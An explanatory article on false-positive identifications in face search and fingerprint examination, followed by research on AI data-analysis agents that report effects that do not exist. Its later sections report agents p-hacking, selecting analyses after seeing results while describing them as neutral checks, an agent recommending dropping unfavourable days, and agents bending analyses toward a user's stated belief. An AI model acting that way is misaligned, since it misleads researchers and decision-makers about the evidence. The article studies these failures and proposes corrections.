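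The third column below is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people not in the gallery that return at least one candidate. This is the false-claim rate of a face search. The last two columns apply the laboratory's rates to 1,000 searches, 200 of them for people in the gallery.

| Threshold | Present people found | FPIR | Lists with the right person | Lists for absent people |
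|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 100% | 200 | 800 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 200 | 261 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 199 | 105 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 198 | 22 |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 195 | 2 |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 184 | 0 |

The software ranks faces very well, but without a threshold, four out of five lists in this example contain only strangers. A threshold of 0.85 removes almost all of those lists and loses five of the 200 real matches. But the volunteers' photographs were mostly clear. Real matches from a blurred security camera would score lower, so the same threshold would miss more of them.

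A single threshold also affects groups differently. At a threshold of 0.80, the FPIR was 0.04% for white volunteers, 4.0% for Asian volunteers and 5.5% for Black volunteers (9.9% for Black women). At 0.90, the software returned no false candidates, but it found only 87% of the Black volunteers who were in the gallery, compared with 98% of the Asian volunteers.

According to Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, British police chiefs raised the threshold to reduce this bias, then reversed the decision a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%, but that drop doesn't show how many of the lost leads were real. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed every false candidate and only 8% of the true ones,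 though the share of true candidates lost could be much larger with poor images. Police could measure that loss by rerunning solved cases at both thresholds. It could affect many investigations, since POST, the UK Parliament's research office, counts 252,798 searches of this type in England and Wales in 2024.

### Larger galleries, more false candidates

The false match rate (FMR) is the probability that photographs of two different people score above the threshold. For a search to return nobody, every comparison with a stranger must stay below it. If the gallery holds N people and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false candidate is

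FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

Suppose the false match rate (FMR) is one in a million comparisons and the gallery holds a million people. The probability of no false candidate is 0.999999 to the millionth power, or about 37%, so the search has a 63% chance of returning at least one stranger. In a gallery of 12 million, a false candidate would be practically certain. Keeping the false positive identification rate (FPIR) at 0.1% in that gallery would require an FMR of about one in 12 billion.

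The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is roughly the number of people on the watchlist (N) times the false match rate (FMR), as long as that product is small. Grother gives the example of a casino that checks visitors against 500 known cheats with an FMR of one in a million. Each honest visitor has a one in 2,000 chance of a false match, so 10,000 visitors a day produce about five false matches. Computer Weekly reports figures for another police system that follow the same rule, with one false match per 60,000 faces for a watchlist of 1,000 people and one per 6,000 for a watchlist of 10,000.

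Real comparisons are not independent, because some people resemble many others in the gallery. For one 2023 algorithm at a fixed threshold, Grother gives an FMR of about one in 16,000 among Polish men aged 20 to 35 and one in 72 among Nigerian women over 65. If false matches cluster on some probes this way, the formula overstates the average risk for a given average FMR but greatly understates the risk for the people most affected. Grother adds that some algorithms keep their FPIR roughly constant as the gallery grows, so the formula does not describe them.

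Poor images can raise the false match rate too. Grother shows a face image of only 32 by 24 pixels that scores highly against a different person. Software should abstain on such an image, and it needs a separate check of image quality to do so. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, a search often ranked the right person first but with a score too weak to distinguish from a false match.

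On better images, the leading algorithms make very few errors. The trade publication ID Tech reports that, at a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1% in NIST's tests, SenseTime's software missed 0.10% of the people in the gallery and NEC's missed 0.15%. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which ranked first in NIST's latest test with a gallery of 12 million, says that its errors in matching border photographs to visa photographs fell by more than 40% from its 2025 entry. These results depend on a threshold. If a police force turns it off, even the best software returns a list of strangers whenever the suspect is not in the gallery.

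### From candidate to arrest

A list of similar faces contains only candidates. An investigator who treats one of them as an identification adds the claim that this person is the suspect.

Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024 after a face search matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges in his lawsuit that the department's own policy treats a face match only as a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge allowed the case to continue, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI match. McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026) describes a woman who spent six months in jail after a false match. She alleges that police in North Dakota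 had no other evidence against her. CBS News counts more than a dozen such arrests in recent years. That count can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it covers only known cases and omits the number of searches.

An officer who compares the two photographs and agrees that they look alike adds little evidence, because the software chose the candidate from a huge number of people for that resemblance. Useful corroboration has to come from other sources, such as bank records or proof of where the person was.

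### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners made the same mistake in 2004, after bombs on trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A computer search returned 20 candidates, none of whom had left the print, but an FBI examiner identified the fourth, an Oregon lawyer named Brandon Mayfield, as the source. Two colleagues and an independent expert appointed by the court agreed. Spanish police had told the FBI that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its conclusion. Mayfield spent two weeks in custody before Spanish police matched the print to an Algerian man.

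The US Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and blamed the unusual similarity of the two prints. Such similarity is more likely to turn up in a search of millions of fingerprints. The inspector general also found that examiners had reasoned backwards, because after seeing features in Mayfield's clear print, they began to find them in the blurred one from Madrid.

### How often examiners are wrong

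An FBI committee responded by recommending a large test of examiners. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) had 169 examiners each compare about 100 pairs of prints. The non-matching pairs came from searches of an FBI database covering 58 million people, so they were hard to tell apart. Examiners first judged whether the print from the scene was good enough to use. If it was, they saw the second print and answered "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". An exclusion is a null report, while answering "inconclusive" or judging the first print unusable is an abstention.

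The examiners made six false identifications in 4,083 comparisons of non-matching prints, a false positive rate of 0.1%. They wrongly excluded 7.5% of the matching ones. Eighty-five percent of the examiners made at least one false exclusion, although 65% of all the examiners said they knew of none in their own work since training.

The 0.1% is the share of non-matching pairs that examiners wrongly identified as matches, though the National Institute of Justice, a US research agency, explains it as one error in every 1,000 identifications. The share of identifications that are wrong also depends on how many of the pairs match. In the study, 59% of the pairs matched, and 99.8% of identifications were correct. If only 1,000 of 100,000 pairs matched, as could happen when examiners compare long lists of candidates, then at the study's rates they would identify about 600 of the matching pairs and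 145 of the others, so about one identification in five would be wrong.

A second examiner could catch most of these errors. No two examiners in the study made the same false identification. *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners* retested some of the examiners and found that they repeated none of their false identifications but 30% of their false exclusions. False exclusions may therefore have more to do with the prints. In the 2011 study, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded one matching pair because one of the prints was badly distorted.

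### Scoring "inconclusive"

Hicklin, Richetelli and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions*, repeated the test with 156 examiners and a newer FBI database. Each examiner was assigned 100 pairs, 80 of which did not match. To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025* that nobody told the examiners this proportion.

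| Answer | Matching pairs | Non-matching pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% |
| Exclusion | 4.2% | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Print not good enough to compare | 15.8% | 17.2% |

If every answer other than "identification" counts as making no claim, these examiners have a d' of about 3.2, which means they discriminate well. Their c is about 1.3, a very strict criterion, which means they would rather miss a match than accuse the wrong person.

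The error rate depends on how one counts the inconclusive answers in the third row. On non-matching pairs, errors make up 0.2% of all answers and 0.3% of definite ones. If every inconclusive answer counted as an error, the rate would be 13.1%. The corresponding rates for matching pairs are 4.2%, 6.3% and 21.7%. Swofford and colleagues do not count inconclusive answers as errors, while Dror and Scurich count some of them. This dispute matters in court because the two sides could give a jury very different error rates from the same data.

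Dror and Scurich's proposal requires a way to tell which prints were good enough to decide, and other examiners' answers are one guide. In 4.8% of decisions on matching pairs in the 2011 study, the examiner did not make an identification that most other examiners had correctly made. The figure was 23.0% when at least one other examiner, rather than most, had made the identification. The lower figure seems a fairer estimate of needless misses, but the distorted pair shows that the majority can be wrong. Publishing the whole table, as Swofford and colleagues recommend, avoids choosing one definition.

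Individual examiners can also differ widely from the average error rate. One participant made most of the false identifications in the 2025 study. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* found false positive rates of 0.66% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases, but about 80% of the 173 examiners made no false positives or false negatives on bullets, and 79% made none on cartridge cases.

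### When examiners know too much about the case

In an experiment published in 2006, the cognitive neuroscientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues tested whether information about a case changes an examiner's conclusion. They gave each of five experienced fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the same examiner had declared a match about five years earlier, but said it was the pair the FBI had mistakenly matched in the Mayfield case. Only one examiner repeated the original conclusion. Three excluded the pair and one could not decide. The false story had produced null reports that were probably wrong, so context can lead examiners to miss a real match as well as to report a false one.

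Five examiners are too few to estimate how large the effect is, and some might have changed their minds anyway. In a second experiment, Dror and David Charlton had six examiners re-examine eight of their own earlier pairs each. Some pairs came with a comment such as "the suspect has confessed". The examiners changed six of the 48 conclusions, but two of those changes came without any added comment. Examiners are therefore somewhat inconsistent even without outside influence. (The comparable weakness in language models is sycophancy.)

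Dror and others have since developed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking, which controls the order in which an examiner learns things:

1. The examiner studies the print from the scene alone and records its features.
2. The examiner then sees the suspect's print and compares the two. Any later change to the recorded features stays visible in the notes.
3. A case manager passes on other information only if the comparison needs it, and as late as possible.

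The first step guards against the backward reasoning in the Mayfield case. The third step requires some judgment, because an examiner needs to know a few facts about a case, such as what surface a print came from, but not others, such as whether a suspect confessed. In the 2011 study, four of the five scene prints behind the false identifications came from galvanized metal treated with glue vapour and grey powder, which often made the ridges light instead of dark.

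A second examiner should also work without knowing the first one's conclusion. Ulery and colleagues point out that hiding the answer is not enough if laboratories send only identifications for checking, because the request itself then reveals the answer. The checker's pile has to include exclusions and inconclusive cases. Checking exclusions is expensive, since there are so many, but it could greatly reduce misses. Ulery and colleagues estimate that two examiners would both wrongly exclude a matching pair only 0.85% of the time, compared with 5.3% for one examiner. (The second figure is lower than 7.5% because it includes prints that examiners rejected as unusable.)

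### Can vision-language models tell strangers apart?

Developers train face-search software on large sets of labelled faces. General vision-language models mostly lack this training, but users can still ask them whether two photographs show the same person. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026) asked nine small open models this question in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, requesting a number from 0 to 100 as the answer. They excluded one, LLaVA-NeXT, because it gave only two different numbers.

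About half of the pairs in each of two datasets, IJB-C and RFW, showed different people. IJB-C has many images per person, so the researchers could average a model's answers, but RFW has fewer. The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and misses are equally common. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | IJB-C | RFW |
|---|---|---|
| FaceLLM-8B, trained for faces | 5.1% | 29.5% |
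| Qwen2-VL-7B | 8.5% | 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 10.4% | 35.0% |
| Idefics3-8B | 11.2% | 35.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 33.7% | near 50% |

Even the best of these rates would be useless for a search. With a false match rate of 5.1%, comparing a probe with 100 strangers would produce at least one false match more than 99% of the time. A stricter threshold would help, but only four of the models gave scores finely graded enough to reach a false match rate of 0.1%.

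*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) also includes thousands of non-matching pairs, but it tests only the models' image encoders, not the answers a user would read. Both studies concern faces, so their rates may not carry over to fingerprints or handwriting. The largest model that Öztürk and colleagues tested has about 8 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of late 2026.

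Öztürk and colleagues also chose each threshold afterwards, using the correct answers. Their rates therefore measure how well the models can separate strangers from matches, not how readily they would declare a match if a user asked. The prompt did not allow a model to answer that an image was too poor to compare. A detective would more likely show a model one photograph and a page of suspects, and a test of that situation would need some pages where the right answer is "none of them".

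## How often do data-analysis agents report effects that do not exist?

A data-analysis agent is a language model that writes and runs analysis code on a dataset and reports a conclusion. An agent looking for effects has the same problem as a face search in a large gallery, because every extra comparison is another chance of a false match. If a dataset contains no real effects and the agent runs k independent tests at the 5% significance level, the formula for face searches gives the chance that at least one looks significant:

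1 − 0.95^k

When no real effects exist, the chance of getting at least one significant result at the 5% threshold is 5% for one test, 40% for 10 independent tests, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. Tests on the same data usually overlap, as when one test uses employment and another uses income, and this tends to lower these figures. If an agent runs 20 tests and reports only the best result, which researchers call p-hacking, the reader doesn't learn about the other 19.

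### Looking before choosing

An agent can make the same error unintentionally. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) give the example of an agent that studies how a minimum wage affected employment and can test either teenagers or adults. The agent looks at the change in both groups, then tests only the group with the larger change. If the two estimates are equally precise, that group also has the smaller p-value. Although the agent ran only one test, it will report a false effect as often as if it had run both and kept the smaller p-value, which is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75% of the time. The agent's code may be correct and its description accurate, but the p-value still overstates the evidence.

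Statisticians call such choices the "garden of forking paths". *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) argues that agents make selective analysis much easier, and that readers can rarely detect it from the final report alone. In one of the applications that Gunsilius and colleagues studied, 98% of agents had run some analysis before they wrote a script for their final one.

### Asked for a compelling finding

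Gunsilius and colleagues simulated 100 datasets from a trial of an imaginary employment program that had no effect on any measured outcome. Each dataset had 2,000 participants at four sites, half of them assigned to the program at random. The data recorded nine outcomes, such as employment, earnings and health, 6 and 12 months later.

The prompt told the agent that the team needed "one compelling, defensible finding to motivate its next study". It encouraged the agent to compare outcomes, follow-up times and groups of participants, and asked it to discuss the exploratory nature of the result. Because this request invites a search for a finding, the rates below do not show how agents would answer a neutral question about whether the program worked.

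The third column combines two of the study's figures to show the share of all reports that led with a significant result and gave no concrete reason to doubt it in the first 800 characters.

| Agent | Reports with p ≤ 0.05 | Significant, with no reason for doubt in the opening | Tests the agent counted (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% | 83% | 90 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% | 62% | 312 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% | 23% | 342 |
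| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 19% | 378 |

The third column is closer to a rate of false pattern claims, because an agent that reports p = 0.01 and immediately adds that the result is probably chance has not misled anyone. By this measure, the two Claude agents did much better than in the first column. In more than half of their reports of a significant result, they stated at the start that the finding failed, for instance after correcting for the number of tests.

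When the researchers ran Luna's chosen analyses on new datasets with no effects, the results were significant 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, as expected from a correct test. The high rates therefore came from choosing the analysis after seeing the data. The researchers also made 102 datasets from the real data of three published studies, shuffling the treatment among participants in two of them and inventing a treatment for the third. Luna reported a significant effect in 97% of these datasets.

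When Ishikawa and colleagues allowed models to answer "random", most false rules disappeared. Gunsilius and colleagues did not try offering "no effect" as an acceptable answer, so it is unclear how much of the problem that would remove.

*Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) used a more neutral task. In each of 350 simulated samples, which had either one real predictor or none, agents chose a model for forecasting investment returns and then judged whether it would beat a benchmark. When there was no real predictor, all four agents reported success more often than a conventional test did. When the researchers matched the false-positive rates, none of the three commercial agents clearly found more real predictors than the test, and the fourth agent, an open-weight model, found fewer. Adding one sentence that set a 5% significance level reduced both false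 positives and correct detections for the commercial agents. The sentence seems to have made those agents require more evidence without making them better at telling real predictors from noise.

### Correcting a p-value by replaying the agent

A human analyst cannot forget a dataset and start again, but an agent can. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to estimate how much an agent's choice of analysis depended on the result:

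1. The agent analyses the full data, reports a p-value and saves a program that repeats only its chosen analysis.
2. The researcher draws many random subsamples and runs the program on each. A subsample is "favourable" if its p-value is at or below the one the agent reported.
3. The researcher gives fresh copies of the agent the original prompt with a subsample in place of the full data, and records how often they choose the same analysis on favourable subsamples and on the others.

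The correction multiplies the reported p-value by a number called the selection multiplier, λ:

λ = rate of choosing the analysis on favourable data / overall rate of choosing it

corrected p = p × λ

In datasets with no effect, a valid test gives a p-value at or below p in a share p of cases. The overall rate is therefore p × (rate on these favourable datasets) + (1 − p) × (rate on the others).

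Suppose an agent reports p = 0.03 and λ is 2.42. The corrected p-value is 0.03 × 2.42, or about 0.073, so the result is no longer significant. If there is no effect, an analysis fixed in advance gives p ≤ 0.03 in 3% of datasets. This agent is 2.42 times as likely to choose the analysis in those datasets as overall, so those datasets make up 7.3% of the cases in which it chooses the analysis. If the agent would have chosen the analysis whatever the result, λ is 1 and the p-value stays the same. λ depends on p, so a researcher has to estimate it separately for each reported result.

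The researchers counted a corrected result as significant only if the upper confidence limit of the corrected p-value was below 0.05. In some simulations, they also gave the program a real effect on employment to see how often the correction would hide it. All the figures are for Luna.

| Data | Agent's own p-value significant | Corrected result significant | Employment test fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
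| Simulated, no effect | 98% | 5.1% | about 5% |
| Real studies, no effect | 97% | 5.9% | not applicable |
| Simulated, employment up 6.2 points | 100% | 49.5% | 78.8% |
| Simulated, employment up 9.6 points | 100% | 87.9% | 99.0% |

The correction removed nearly all the false findings but missed half of the smaller real effects. The 5.1% also depends partly on how the researchers scored missing answers. In 19 of the 99 usable datasets, no replay chose the original analysis, so the researchers could not estimate a correction and counted all 19 results as not significant. On unfavourable subsamples, replays chose the original analysis only 0.31% of the time, so the estimates of λ were imprecise, with a median of 19 and a typical confidence interval from 7 to 44.

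A simpler method is to let the agent explore half of the data and then test its chosen analysis on the other half. Gunsilius and colleagues set this aside because it restricts the agent. A rough calculation suggests that it would have done almost as well as the replay test here. If the agent settled on employment in the first half, a test on the second half would detect the smaller effect about 50% of the time and the larger about 85%. When Luna had picked an outcome with a real effect, the replay test detected the smaller effect 56% of the time and the larger 89%. Splitting the data would lead the agent to pick the wrong outcome more often, but it needs one run of the agent instead of hundreds.

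### Assumptions and cost

The proof that the correction works assumes that people do not revise the prompt after seeing results. It also assumes that the sampled people, or groups of people, are independent of one another, which excludes most time series and map data. The chosen test must be valid when fixed in advance. Finally, the agent must describe its own analysis truthfully and recognise when a replay has chosen the same one, an assumption Gunsilius and colleagues call "trust your agent". For weaker models, they recommend having a stronger one check the matches.

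Two other assumptions are harder to meet. First, the agent must favour significant results at least about as strongly in a small subsample as in the full data. But a subsample can hide a faint pattern that attracted the agent in the full data, and more replays will not fix this. Second, the agent must choose the same analysis reasonably often. An open request such as "find me something interesting" can lead to so many different analyses that none recurs, so the method is weakest for the requests that encourage the most searching.

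Replays also take a lot of time and money. The researchers used 240 to 640 replays for each simulated dataset and up to 3,000 for a real one. In some experiments, choosing an analysis took an agent up to 157,000 times as long as running it. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, paid a median of $3.17 for one agent's first analysis of stock-market data. At that price, 1,000 replays would cost about $3,200, which a research team might pay to check an important result but not to check every regression.

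### Immigration and minimum wages

Gunsilius and colleagues also applied the correction to two real questions. In the first, Luna received survey answers from 154,921 people in 46 countries. A fictional researcher wanted to know whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state, and asked Luna to lead with the most compelling finding. Luna ran the same regression for six welfare questions and chose the one about support for the unemployed because "it has the clearest negative estimate". In countries where the immigrant share of the population was 10 percentage points higher, this support was 4.6 points lower on a 100-point scale (p = 0.0123).

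In replays, Luna chose this analysis on 79 of 500 favourable subsamples and 32 of 500 others, so λ was 2.42. The corrected p-value was 0.030, and its upper limit was still below 0.05. Luna had described its look at the other outcomes as a "breadth check", not a decision driven by results, but the replays show that the results influenced its choice. The finding survived the correction, but the correction deals only with selection. Countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways, so this result does not establish that immigration lowers support.

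The second application used data from a 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Each agent was prompted to report the "most statistically compelling finding" among the analyses it could justify. The table shows each agent's result.

| Agent | Reported p | λ | Corrected p | Upper limit |
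|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.025 | 1.72 | 0.043 | 0.052 |
| GPT-6.1-Terra | 0.028 | 1.79 | 0.051 | 0.058 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.027 | 1.98 | 0.053 | 0.062 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.041 | 1.00 | 0.041 | 0.042 |

Luna reported that the wage rise had added about three employees per restaurant. After correction, none of the three GPT results passed the researchers' test. Sonnet's choice did not appear to depend on the result. In 97% of its replays, it did not lead with the statistically strongest result. It sometimes recognised the famous dataset, but behaved the same way when the researchers disguised the data. Yet Sonnet reported significant effects in 74% of the simulated datasets, so good behaviour in one analysis does not show that an agent is generally safe.

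These applications test the method less strictly than the simulations do, because nobody knows the true effects. The subsamples also contained more than a third of the countries or restaurants, but the proof requires subsamples to be a small fraction of the data.

In its minimum-wage replays, Luna chose each way of measuring employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the most significant result. AI reviewers still judged 99.5% of the final analyses to be methodologically sound. A reviewer who reads only the final analysis would be unlikely to notice the problem, since each choice was reasonable on its own.

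### Why the agents' own corrections fall short

Many agents tried to correct for their searches. One simple method, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each p-value by the number of tests. It limits the risk of any false finding if the analyst sets the list of tests in advance and includes every test they might report.

Agents instead count the tests they happened to run. In its minimum-wage analysis, Sol counted 26 tests and used a variant of Bonferroni that raised its p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. On subsamples of the same data, it counted from 6 to 194 tests. Its replays produced 129 distinct analyses, and correcting for 38 would have raised the p-value to 1. Sol's correction therefore made the finding statistically insignificant, even though it covered too few tests to give a guarantee.

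Agents also applied corrections inconsistently. In the simulations with no effects, Luna corrected 58% of its significant findings, and the other three agents corrected nearly all of theirs. But only 7% to 25% of these reports gave the corrected p-value in the opening, and the agents never returned it as their result. The instructions probably contributed to this, because they asked for a program that reran only the chosen test without repeating the search. A reader who read the whole report and used the corrected p-value would probably accept fewer false findings than the first table in this section implies.

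These corrections can also hide real effects. The researchers took 49 simulated datasets that had a moderate real effect on employment and for which Sol had reported the same analysis. Sol's own corrections kept 30 of the 49 effects, while a correction based on how Sol chooses its analyses kept 39. However, the second correction used fresh simulated data with no effects, which a researcher with one real dataset would not have.

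### Company experiments

Companies often test a change to a product by showing it to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest, a method called A/B testing. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta's employees analyse these tests. The language model selects which procedures to run, but ordinary code calculates every number it reports.

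This design stops the agent from inventing numbers, but not from choosing data selectively. In "a number of sessions", the agent recommended p-hacking, for example by removing days with unfavourable results. Some employees asked for this fairly directly. One asked whether any seven-day period was significant, and another asked the agent to find a valid reason to drop a date that kept the result from being significant. A four-week test contains four non-overlapping seven-day periods, so even without a real effect, the chance that at least one is significant at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Including overlapping periods raises it further.

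Daley and colleagues do not say how many sessions this involved, so their report shows that the problem occurs at work but not how often. They observe that an extra comparison used to take an analyst hours and now takes seconds. Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across measures or periods, and for exclusions or test extensions made after seeing the results. Employees may explore freely when looking for a fault, but a decision to launch a product should rest on measures, success criteria and a duration fixed before the test began.

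### The same data, different answers

Agents can also disagree when nobody asks for a significant result. Gao and Xiao gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked how six features of the market had changed. All 150 agents found that the gap between buying and selling prices had narrowed, typically by about 6% a year. The 90 agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it had grown by about 6% a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it had fallen by nearly 5% a year.

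Neither group had invented a pattern. The question specified only "daily trading volume", which could mean the value of trades or the number of shares. The fund's price roughly doubled over the period, so the value rose while the number of shares fell. But someone who wanted to report growth or decline could have chosen the measure that showed it and defended that choice.

Agreement between agents can be misleading too, because copies of one model tend to choose the same methods. All 50 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 measured market efficiency with one type of statistic, while 87 of the 100 running Claude Sonnet 4.6 used another. Written reviews by other AI agents did not reduce the spread of results. Showing the agents five highly rated reports did reduce it on some questions, but much of the reduction came from imitation. The five reports disagreed on trading volume, and 78 of the 90 agents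 that had measured it in dollars switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had measured it in shares switched to dollars.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, found similar disagreement in 4,946 analyses of three datasets, even though they told each agent exactly which quantity to estimate. An AI auditor rejected a third of the analyses for faults such as invented results. Agents whose analyses passed still disagreed about whether people who watched more television news had policy views that matched their ideology more closely or less closely. The attitudes assigned to the agents also affected how often they supported a hypothesis. Such disagreement shows that a conclusion is fragile, but it does not show which answer is wrong. Researchers can identify wrong answers by using simulated data, because they know the true effect.

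### Preregistration

Researchers guard against p-hacking by preregistering a study, which means publishing the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data. Preregistration offers less protection when a language model produces the data, for example by labelling texts, because a researcher can try many prompts in private and preregister the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that the researcher commit to a prompt, settings and analysis, and then run them on the first suitable model released afterwards, because the researcher can't have tuned the prompt to that model. In their data, the average wait for such a model would have been about two weeks.

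They tested this with 20 models and 11 combinations of prompts and settings. In one task, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, before AI tools that could write them were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of food diaries and chose the day with fewer calories. The later day should be chosen half the time. A combination counted as a "hack" if a model called at least 3% of the reviews AI-written or chose the later day at least 53% of the time. In the first task, 17 of 23 hacks (74%) did not recur with the next model, and in the second, 32 of 44 (73%) did not. In the researchers' own preregistered test, six of seven hacks did not carry over. The method also found real differences in calories about as often as repeating the measurement on the same model did.

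The diary result is weaker than it looks. A model that chose between the days by coin toss would still reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time, so chance alone would make about 69% of such "hacks" disappear on the next model, close to the 73% observed. By the researchers' own calculation, a result would need to reach 59% to be significant, and only two of the 44 hacks did. The test shows that small chance deviations rarely repeat, but it contains few cases of strong manipulation.

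Thomas and colleagues studied models that label data, not agents that choose an analysis. If the preregistered prompt asked for a compelling finding, waiting for a new model would not stop that model from searching for one. To protect against an agent's search, the researcher has to preregister the analysis itself and, ideally, test it on data that neither the researcher nor the agent has seen.

### Trying to refute the finding

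Agents also make it easier to check a claim. In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose that researchers who use agents on existing data should publish each finding together with serious attempts to refute it. Reviewers could run their own agents to try to refute the main claim. Fa and Culjak add that further analysis cannot replace new experiments, and that a result should count as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it.

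To show the need for this, they gave two agents the same American health survey. They asked one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no correlation. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first reported a small association (p = 0.0006), and the second reported none (p = 0.855).

These results conflict less than the p-values suggest. The first agent estimated a change of −0.0045 points on the depression scale per unit of vitamin D in the blood. The second agent's confidence interval ran from −0.0050 to +0.0060, which includes the first agent's estimate and is more than twice as wide as the first agent's interval. The second agent may have got its null result partly by choosing a less precise analysis, which could hide a real pattern.

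POPPER, a system that Kexin Huang and colleagues published in 2025, automates attempts to refute a hypothesis. Its agents design successive tests that the hypothesis should pass if it is true. The system converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. It then multiplies the e-values together, and if there is no effect, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Repeatedly adding tests with ordinary p-values inflates the false-positive rate, but POPPER avoids this problem provided each test is valid. According to Fa and Culjak, POPPER checked hypotheses as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians did, and in much less time. But it uses only existing databases, and its error analysis includes a case in which an agent wrongly concluded that a gene was regulated in a type of blood cell.

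An agent told to refute a finding can also run so many checks that one fails by chance. Suppose it runs 20 independent checks on a real effect, each with an 80% chance of detecting it. The chance that at least one check fails is 1 − 0.8^20, or about 99%, so an agent that reported only the failures could discredit almost any true result. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance which checks the agent will run and how many failures would count against the finding.

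## How does a user's suspicion change the result?

An agent that has to find any compelling result can search in every direction, but most users already suspect something specific and often tell the agent what it is. Suppose a researcher believes that immigration reduces support for the welfare state. This belief could affect the agent's report in three ways. The agent might run a different analysis, such as one that measures immigration in a way that tends to give negative estimates. It might run its usual analyses but report the most negative one. Or it might report its usual estimate in stronger words, describing a small, uncertain decline as clear evidence of a backlash. A reader who compared only the numbers in two reports would miss this last change.

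Researchers may call any of these sycophancy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that the term has no consistent definition. People have used it for agreeing with a false claim, for excessive praise and for withholding criticism, so two studies of "sycophancy" may measure different things.

### Stating a belief

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou gave agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions. One was whether immigration affects support for the welfare state, and the others concerned coffee, social media and gut bacteria. Each agent received a short paragraph stating a belief and an instruction to analyse the data rigorously, but no request for a particular result. It then fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, using the earlier results to decide what to try next. Finally,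 it chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

Agents with a pro-immigration belief tended to report that immigration raises support for welfare, while agents with an anti-immigration belief tended to report that it lowers it. For each percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population, the two groups' estimates of the change in support differed by 2.0 percentage points on average. Human research teams with opposing views differed by 2.8 points on the same data.

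The two groups of agents got almost the same results in the first round. The gap widened as they saw more results and again when they chose a final statistical model, so both the analyses they ran and the result they selected contributed. For example, models that used the number of immigrants living in a country mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used the number arriving more often gave positive ones. The pro-immigration agents used arrivals more often. Agents also interpreted the same result differently. When a simple model gave a negative estimate, an anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence, but a pro-immigration agent attributed it to other differences between countries and added controls.

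The researchers then shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years, which breaks any real link with attitudes. The agents' conclusions still diverged, by 0.8 points. Even a well-founded belief about immigration is not evidence about shuffled data, so this gap is purely an error. It is 40% as large as the gap on the real data.

An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 final analyses (86%), and its pass rate was similar for both sides. It saw a summary of the chosen model but not the 99 alternatives. It also wasn't very discerning. Three people with doctoral-level statistical training judged each of 40 analyses, and the majority passed 31. The AI agreed with the majority on 28 of the 40, fewer than the 31 it would have matched by passing everything.

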